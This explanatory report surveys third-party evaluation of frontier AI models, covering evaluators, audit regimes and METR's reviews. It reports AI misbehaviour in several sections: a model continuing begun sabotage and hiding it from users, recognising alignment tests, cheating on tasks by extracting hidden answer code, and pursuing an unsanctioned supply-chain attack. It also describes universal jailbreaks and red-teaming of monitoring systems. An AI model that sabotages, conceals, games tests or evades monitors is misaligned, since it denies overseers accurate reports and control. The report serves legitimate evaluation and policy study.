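# Third-party evaluators of frontier AI models: who tests, who judges, and who explains the results to regulators

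## What is a third-party evaluator?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators include nonprofits, businesses and government institutes. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at a year behind the state of the art, so an unchanged model can stop counting as a frontier model as newer ones advance.

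The company that trains a frontier model, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, is its developer. Developers test their own models and know them better than any outsider does. Brundage and colleagues still want outside tests, because members of a close-knit team can persuade each other to dismiss their doubts, and a company in a hurry to release a product has an incentive to conclude that it is ready. Outsiders may be free of that conflict of interest, but they often have too little information to assess the risk.

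### The developer's rules and reports

Outside tests fit into a process the developer has already set out in its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks typically have two stages. The developer first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

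OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's version is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy first.

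A model keeps changing until release, and the developer saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Outside testers may get an earlier checkpoint than the one the public uses, so their results may not fully apply to the released model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, considers doing most of its testing on earlier, similar models to gain time, but acknowledges that nobody has settled what counts as similar.

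### What the tests look for

Evaluators test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, on all three, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the results.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to succeed. Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of them, and none of the nine in the hardest group. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because better prompts, better tools or more time might have produced a solution. OpenAI therefore treats capability results as a lower bound.

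The methods vary a lot in how long they take. AI Security Institute staff start with automated question sets, which they can finish in a few days. Another language model grades the answers against an expert's rubric. In agent tasks, staff give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a string of text hidden on a target computer. They also have specialists probe the model by hand, and they run human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The most thorough round takes several weeks, which is a real constraint when a release is close.

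Propensity is what a model tends to do without anybody pushing it. UK AISI gave Sol AI safety research tasks and found no confirmed sabotage. It also gave Sol tasks where sabotage had already begun, and Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of those runs. In 76% of the runs where it continued, Sol discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but did not disclose it to the user.

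Numbers like these are harder to interpret than a capability score, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which looks for strategic deception, found that Sol mentioned being under an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may just mention them less in its writing.

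Safeguards such as trained refusals, automated monitors and account bans restrict users' access to a model's capabilities. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer prohibits. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in every round of its tests on Sol's cyber safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI had given the institute more help than a real attacker would get, including access to the safety monitor's reasoning, so these times don't predict how long a criminal would need. OpenAI then worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects that further testing would uncover similar ones.

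Evaluators who test a model's capabilities want a version with the safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Those who test the safeguards need them on.

### Third parties, audits and certificates

The "third" in "third-party" comes from older kinds of product testing. In a first-party assessment, the maker tests its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with a stake in the product, typically a customer, tests it, though people in AI also use the term for a contractor the developer hires. A third party is independent of both the maker and the customer.

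Developers and third-party evaluators can run the same kind of test. OpenAI tested Sol on 350 virology questions, and it scored 55.5%, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk, but OpenAI ran the test, so this was a first-party assessment. SecureBio also ran its own tests on Sol and reported a score of 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test.

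The line between a contractor and a third party is blurry in practice. The Frontier Model Forum counts "supplementation" among the functions of third-party assessment, in which outsiders provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's own testing. That sounds a lot like contracting. In the sample contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the outside assessor is called the "Supplier" and needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline payment. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies but uses a good deal of free model access.

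An evaluation measures something, such as a success rate. An audit checks a claim or practice against a criterion, which might be an industry standard or the developer's own framework. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the umbrella term and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous checks based on deep access to non-public information.

Some outside work is close to an audit but isn't called one. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, working from an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). It examined the developer's case for safety rather than testing the model's capabilities. Sometimes a review is the only practical option. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned them for harm to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the infrastructure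 to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method and changed the final process in response.

Red-teaming means playing the attacker. OpenAI uses the term for stress-testing safeguards. AI Security Institute staff also use it for experts probing what a model can do, so readers can't tell from the term alone what a red team tested.

Certification would be the strongest conclusion an evaluator could give, since it means saying with confidence that a system is safe. After about a year of testing, UK AISI thought the science was not mature enough for that. METR's experience with Sol in 2026 gives little reason to think this has changed.

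### One model's path through outside testing

OpenAI decided which private organisations would test Sol before release, and when. Four private red-teaming organisations got access from 3 June 2026. An evaluator can decline an invitation but cannot test an unreleased model without one. METR (2026) limits information about such a model to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename.

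The developer also decided what each evaluator could see. In its 26 June report on Sol, METR (2026) lists what it had access to: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide, and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR designed the testing. Its standard measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. Sol's cheating made the measurement unreliable. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

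The estimated time horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs. If METR scored them as failures, which is its normal rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well past the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

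METR considers none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own scores from other benchmarks, which the company had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text before publication. According to METR, there was an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight. Terms differ between projects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could redact their own non-public information,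 but METR sent them the draft to notify them and did not ask for approval.

OpenAI wrote the system card, including a summary of METR's report. It labels the summary as its own and links to the original. The summary gives the high rate of cheating, METR's distrust of the measurement, and METR's conclusion about automated research. It also includes OpenAI's explanation of the cheating, which is that Sol may have become better at following instructions and more persistent. The summary omits the three estimates, so someone who reads only the card learns that the measurement failed but not by how much.

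The last step was release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, informed by a safeguards report that the company has published only in summary, and the company then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the launch statement of 26 June, announced only a limited preview. OpenAI had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and at the government's request it restricted the preview to partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that the government had approved the first users. The model was broadly available by 9 July.

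### How the practice grew

Third-party evaluation of frontier models is recent. In March 2023, ARC Evals, a team inside a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would split off from the nonprofit, and it renamed itself METR that December. The tests are the earliest model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. They were an informal pilot under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal agreement that the results would affect the models' release, and METR has never claimed that they were an audit.

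The British government began building its own testing team, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In roughly its first year, the institute reported on four large language models, ran several pre-release tests and began joint testing with its American counterpart. Developers took part voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. In 2024, METR also published evaluations of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with the companies that developed them.

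METR argued in January 2025, though, that a test just before release comes late if the developer's own staff have been using the model for some time. In 2026 evaluators began working inside the companies, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR had explained in its report on Sol that it wanted to work inside the companies because future models might learn to evade monitoring and so only look better behaved, which nobody could rule out without deep access to internal systems.

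### Measuring, judging and deciding

Outside testing involves three jobs: measuring what a model can do, judging the risk, and deciding what to do about it. UK AISI's cyber tests on Sol illustrate all three. The institute had Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network ten times. Sol completed it seven times, against two for GPT-5.5. From this, the institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, provided that it already had a way in and somebody had told it to attack. It added that real networks are larger and more complicated. OpenAI decided what to do about Sol, classing it as High but not Critical in cybersecurity, adding safeguards and releasing it.

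UK AISI did some of the measuring and some of the judging. So did OpenAI, which also made the decisions alone, apart from the government's request about the preview. Moving more of this work to separate bodies would mean more handovers, and information can be lost in each one, as METR's three estimates were after a single handover.

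## Who tests frontier models, and why is the work split?

In late 2026, nonprofits, specialist firms, a large consultancy and several government institutes share the outside testing of frontier models. Most of them cover only a few kinds of risk, and none tests a model for everything.

The work is split partly because it requires different skills. Someone who can break into a computer network usually can't tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* goes further and questions whether people who attack a company's security should work in the same organisation as those who judge its overall risk. Some tests also draw on classified information that private bodies can't easily get. Developers have a conflict of interest, which is a reason not to leave all the testing to them.

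### Private evaluators

Besides measuring time horizons, METR tests whether one model can catch another pursuing a hidden task, and it has tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first randomised trial of this, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Newer models seem to speed them up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR no longer trusts the method because some developers refused to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up. The raw results therefore probably understate the effect.

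Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for analysing what AI agents do. It also checks developers' own tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project at OpenAI that Transluce agreed to in November 2026. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

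SecureBio covers biology. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and compares models on benchmarks. Much of its work needs no special access, so it can study models without an invitation from the developer.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their successors', and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken in the US Senate about misaligned AI.

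Irregular, the security company that tested Sol's ability to exploit software flaws, recommends starting from the decision a test is meant to inform. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* gives the examples of a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy and a regulator deciding whether it needs stricter access controls. The developer and the regulator might well need different tests of the same model.

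Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It is one of four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), along with Apollo, METR and Transluce.

Accenture is new to this field and far larger than the other evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a programme of red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). One argument for choosing Accenture is that it knows how large businesses use AI in practice. It is also Anthropic's commercial partner, and the two design products together for corporate clients.

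### Government institutes

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

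The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees, which is hard to reconcile with more than 100 technical staff plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The article also reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's budget. These figures are forecasts, and the companies haven't said how much of the money will pay for tests.

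The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered unreleased models. This is not necessarily more work than the British total of 30 models, since an institute can evaluate the same model several times. NIST's announcement gives no budget or headcount for CAISI.

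The May agreements brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, notes that CAISI already had voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The article counts 11 jurisdictions, including India, Singapore and the EU, that have followed the British and American model with institutes or similar bodies. Some of these jurisdictions cooperate directly. Korea and Singapore, for example, recently finished joint tests of whether AI agents leak data.

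An international network of institutes also gives members a place to compare methods. There are limits to what they can share, because a technique that draws out a dangerous capability for testing would also help someone misuse it.

The EU's testers work in the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable regulator above them.

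| Organisation | Legal form | Speciality | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous agents, AI research by AI, monitoring | Developers, safety researchers, policymakers |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Agent behaviour, quality of developers' own tests | Developers, the public |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risk | Developers, biosecurity specialists |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Benchmarks and trends | Researchers, policymakers, journalists |
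| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Scheming | Developers, lawmakers |
| Irregular | Private company | Cyber capabilities and security | Developers |
| Goodfire | Private company | Interpretability | Developers, researchers |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Listed company | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic |
| UK AISI | Part of a government department | Cyber and chemical-biological misuse, safeguards, alignment, control | Ministers, security agencies, allied governments, developers |
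| CAISI | Part of a federal agency | National security capabilities | Federal agencies, developers |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | General-purpose models | The Commission |
| International network | Group of government bodies | Testing methods | Member institutes |

### What a government institute can and cannot do

The clearest advantage of a state evaluator is access to secrets. To judge a risk, testers need to work out how a capability could lead to harm. According to the AI Security Institute, doing this in detail often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. For example, if a model can supply one missing step in making a nerve agent, how much that matters depends on what hostile groups already know, and an intelligence agency is more likely than a nonprofit to have information about that.

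CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from across the US government can take part in the testing, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

State evaluators can also reach senior officials quickly. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A nonprofit can publish a report or testify when invited, but it can't brief a minister on a classified finding the same day.

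Neither institute normally has the power to stop a release. UK AISI describes its role as supporting the companies' safety decisions. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", and the testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary. OpenAI did limit the preview of Sol at the US government's request.

This makes the institutes' access fragile. If a developer can withdraw from testing, an institute has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as a private evaluator does. UK AISI describes its close collaboration with AI companies as one of its strengths because it gives the institute privileged access to their development methods. That is probably true, but the collaboration is also the sort of dependence that critics worry about in private evaluators.

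UK AISI publishes some of its findings even though it is part of government. In October 2026, it published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. That month it also published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on.

### Lessons from other industries

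Governments had to inspect other dangerous technologies before AI. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU. They cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

Audit regimes differ in who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

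To explain the differences, they rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- how much harm the product could do to outsiders
- how uncertain the risks are
- how costly it is to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is

The other factors are public concern, market concentration and how rare the auditors' skills are. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. Fewer firms need fewer audits, so a public body can keep up even if it is slower.

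The measurements are rough. Stein and colleagues used the number of Google News results as a proxy for public concern, and the length of technical standards as one proxy for uncertainty. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, and accounting and radio devices 1.43 each.

For advanced AI they gave a range of 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom is not far above financial securities, at 1.5, and the top is higher than nuclear cybersecurity. Because the range is so wide, a government has to judge for itself how dangerous AI is before it can use the comparison, which only suggests what sort of testing regime would fit that judgment.

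The advice for AI comes from a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is and, if it is critical, prioritizes the auditor's independence. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could develop them efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones, which need some or all of the model's internal information. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most checks on company governance and security, and could also run black-box benchmarks, which need only the model's outputs.

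A middle option is the publicly appointed auditor, a private specialist whom a public body selects. An auditor that wants the government to choose it again should do careful work, while one that depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues admit that, in practice, publicly appointed auditors often have conflicts of interest too, for example because they do consulting on the side.

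Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of people. They took staff numbers from other US regulators and scaled them to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900 people, and from medical devices 100 to 200. The method is rough, since it turned the about 40 auditing staff who work in nuclear cybersecurity into 1,250 to 2,000. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. In aviation and medical devices, at least 70% of the staff are technical specialists.

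UK AISI's technical team is at the bottom of that range, although it doesn't try to audit the whole American industry. The study's bigger weakness is that it shows who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that a good fit between auditor and industry makes audits effective, but a regulator could do all the auditing itself and still do it badly.

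The division of labour can also change over time. In aviation, healthcare and other industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. On this view, public bodies would have to play a large role in AI testing first, but that role might be temporary.

### Who should design which test?

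Designing a test and running it may suit different organisations. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider four arrangements for design: a government institute designs the test alone, the institute designs it with contractors, an institute or company funds a third party to design it, or the developer designs it in-house.

The memo, published by the University of Oxford, adapts Stein and colleagues' framework and promises nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, though it numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

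- the subject expertise that the test needs
- whether it needs classified or otherwise sensitive information
- how urgent it is
- whether the designer has good incentives to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the designer needs
- what the design costs
- the technical expertise that the method needs
- how easily somebody else can verify that the test works

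Sorting the work then takes two steps. The first is to find the bodies that can design the test. The second is to choose the most suitable one, based on which would be fastest and which is independent enough. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the choice then depends on whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how quickly.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for developing an advanced bioweapon. The expertise is rare, the designers may need classified data, and the method requires something close to white-box access. Few private bodies can meet all these requirements. The potential harm to outsiders is very large, so independence matters a lot in the second step. Verification strengthens the case for a public designer, because independent researchers can't easily check a test built on secret information.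 Urgency and cost matter less when there are so few candidates. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes and related public bodies should design this test.

The memo doesn't discuss tests of long software tasks, but applying its criteria to one gives a different result. The work needs good software engineers and people who know how to get the most out of AI agents, and the private sector has plenty of both. None of it has to be classified. The same tasks work on many models, so the designer doesn't need access to any model's internals. Other groups can rerun the tasks to check the scores.

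Evaluators have to work quickly to keep up with new models. The tasks behind METR's original time-horizon measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 models had nearly saturated even the expanded set. Longer tasks take more work to prepare, since a skilled person may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a human.

Developers can do this work too, but they have conflicting incentives, because a high score helps sell a model and a low one helps keep it below a danger threshold. An independent specialist funded by grants therefore looks like the best choice, and METR roughly fits that description.

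That settles who should write the tasks, but the cost of running them could eventually favour governments. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that tests with small computing budgets may understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Such tests could plausibly understate performance on long software tasks too.

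Who should run a test depends mainly on secrecy and access to the model, rather than on whether the test concerns biology or software. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider a test of whether a model helps people towards biological weapons using only unclassified information. This is a human uplift study, which needs little access to the model. They recommend that public bodies fund several third parties for it, and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse. The potential harm is large in both cases, as it is in the classified bioweapon test, so it does little to explain the different recommendations.

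The criteria aren't weighted and can conflict. If a new danger is both urgent and severe, the fastest designer may be the developer, which has the worst incentives. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every decision and that the answers will change as risks and methods change. The memo's 15 authors include people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, all of which could gain work from its recommendations.

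### One public evaluator or many private ones?

Some would give most of the work to a single strong public institute. It would hold the secrets in one place, answer to the public and give developers one counterpart. CAISI already has part of this role, as the US government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. Because there are few frontier developers, one institute might be able to test all of their important models.

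Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because frontier AI changes fast and the work takes deep technical skill and sustained access to companies' private information. UK AISI is the best counterexample, since it hired from leading AI companies and set itself up like a start-up inside government. But its success doesn't show that other countries could copy it. The Star notes that many governments lack the technical understanding to police the technology.

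Thurnherr and colleagues worry more about funding. Public budgets can shrink, and if everyone relies on one institute, it becomes a "single point of failure". UK AISI responds that it has long-term funding commitments, though a later government could presumably revise them.

Governments also have their own interests. One purpose of CAISI's agreements is to understand the state of international AI competition. A government that wants its companies to win that competition may not be a neutral judge of whether their models are safe.

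Many competing evaluators would be harder to shut down with a single budget cut, and they could catch each other's mistakes. UK AISI argues that the science improves when more groups work on the same problem in different ways. For example, METR calculated three time horizons for Sol, and a second team with its own tasks might have shown which estimate, if any, was close.

But competition improves quality only if the customer wants it. If developers choose and pay the evaluators, the evaluators may compete to be agreeable. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could accredit evaluators and negotiate access to models on their behalf, so that evaluators depend less on contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, where private firms examine the accounts while public authorities set and enforce the rules. They warn that audits could turn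 into "compliance theater" without public oversight.

A more radical objection is that neither arrangement is worth building. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a writer connected to the campaign group ControlAI argues that evaluations leave outsiders having to show that a model is dangerous, instead of the company having to show that it is safe. The writer also denies that evaluation organisations are really independent.

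One reply to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* cites the history of the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the government required drug makers to prove that their products were safe and effective. The reply argues that this was possible only because earlier rules had laid the groundwork, and that evaluations will be part of any adequate regulation of AI. This seems right, since a company can't prove safety without an accepted way of testing for it. But the law moved the burden of proof onto drug makers, and better tests alone wouldn't have done that.

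Stein and colleagues, Thurnherr and colleagues, and Brundage and colleagues all support a mix of public and private work. The mix in late 2026 differs somewhat from the one Stein and colleagues recommended. As they advised, governments take part in the most secret tests, on weapons and cyberattacks. But the deepest work on scheming and alignment inside OpenAI is going to private groups that the company agreed to let in, and Anthropic chose Accenture. Stein and colleagues would accept auditors chosen by the company only where the risks are well understood and the testing is standardised. Scheming meets neither condition, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

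## Where does measurement end and judgement begin?

Choosing who runs a test does not settle who should interpret the result. UK AISI counted how often Sol completed a simulated network attack and also judged what kind of real network was in danger. Another organisation could have made that judgement from UK AISI's figures and evidence from other sources.

In his 2026 notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes fact generation from evidence analysis. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by testing a model. Evidence analysis means judging what existing evidence shows about risk, whoever produced it. Shlegeris finds it "pretty weird" that people so often treat the two as one activity, and he gives *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example.

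He doubts that one organisation needs to do both, partly because the skills are probably very different. He also suspects that in the period when AI poses the most risk, outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts that matter, and developers should report the rest. Somebody judging the overall risk would then be several steps away from any single test, and would gain little from working alongside the people who ran it.

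The argument depends heavily on that prediction. An analyst who gets most facts from the developer has to notice when one of them is weak, and people who run tests themselves may be better at this. METR does both testing and analysis, so its work in 2026 gives some evidence.

### Other ways in which assessments differ

Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. He calls this "evidence-laundering", a provisional name that he doesn't mean as an insult. Readers have to trust an assessor about any stated fact they can't check, but if the assessor writes only that things look fine for private reasons, they have to trust its reasoning too. The advantage of leaving facts out is that the developer can keep its commercial secrets. Assessors also have secrets, and Shlegeris thinks the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI involve some.

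Sometimes a developer won't share the information an assessor needs. The assessor can then make a best guess, which rewards developers for hiding bad results, or assume the worst, which makes the rating less accurate. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, at first gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the project less credible.

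An assessment can cover current risks or the developer's preparations for future ones. Shlegeris expects risks to look trivial until shortly before they become severe. But anyone who assesses preparations has to make assumptions about future AI, and many people will dispute those assumptions.

Assessors also choose how easy to make comparisons between developers. Easy comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better, but they make it more costly for a company to share something unflattering in private. Shlegeris classifies existing projects in this way, including these four:

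| Project | Job | Relies on the company's undisclosed evidence | Period | Comparing developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and UK AISI | Fact generation | No | Now | Easy |
| AI Lab Watch's ratings | Evidence analysis | No | Now and later | Easy |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Evidence analysis | Yes | Now | Hard |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Both | Slightly, since it doesn't attribute some facts | Now | Very hard, deliberately |

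### METR as a reviewer

METR's time-horizon tests produce measurements, even when the results are as uncertain as they were for Sol. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) instead assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to take actions on its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging decisions inside a major government.

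METR rated each main claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It then graded its objections by how much they affected Anthropic's overall conclusion. METR found no critical issues, which it defined as those that would make it significantly disagree with that conclusion.

METR found significant issues. Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would weaken their results. Anthropic also offered little evidence of what the model could not do, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

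Anthropic shared a draft of its report with METR on 11 February, METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It published reviews of both drafts, so readers can see which problems Anthropic fixed only after METR pointed them out. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original draft.

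METR had used the same method in a pilot the previous autumn. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the count of significant issues fell from six to three between drafts.

The March review includes a clear case of what Shlegeris means by laundering. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted more analysis of the reason, Anthropic explained it privately, and METR withdrew the objection without publishing the explanation. METR did publish that Anthropic had scanned its training environments for bad incentives and that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Readers can decide how much the 4% matters, but they have to take METR's word about the refusals.

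METR also used its own findings. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its infrastructure and how it detected cheating. But the cheating was one reason METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests had caught everything.

### When the evidence doesn't support the conclusion

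METR was harsher in May in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 doing this in any field was very low. METR agreed, but did not think Anthropic's section adequately supported the conclusion.

Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule out that it could, so this part of the argument rested mainly on the same survey of 16 staff.

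The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 2% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could push the results downwards, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries of the conversations, which were all it had seen. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted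 a missing answer as a no.

METR had other objections:

- The survey's title and wording could have encouraged low estimates.
- METR's own trials had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work badly.
- Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.
- A model could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if it ran every experiment while humans chose the direction.

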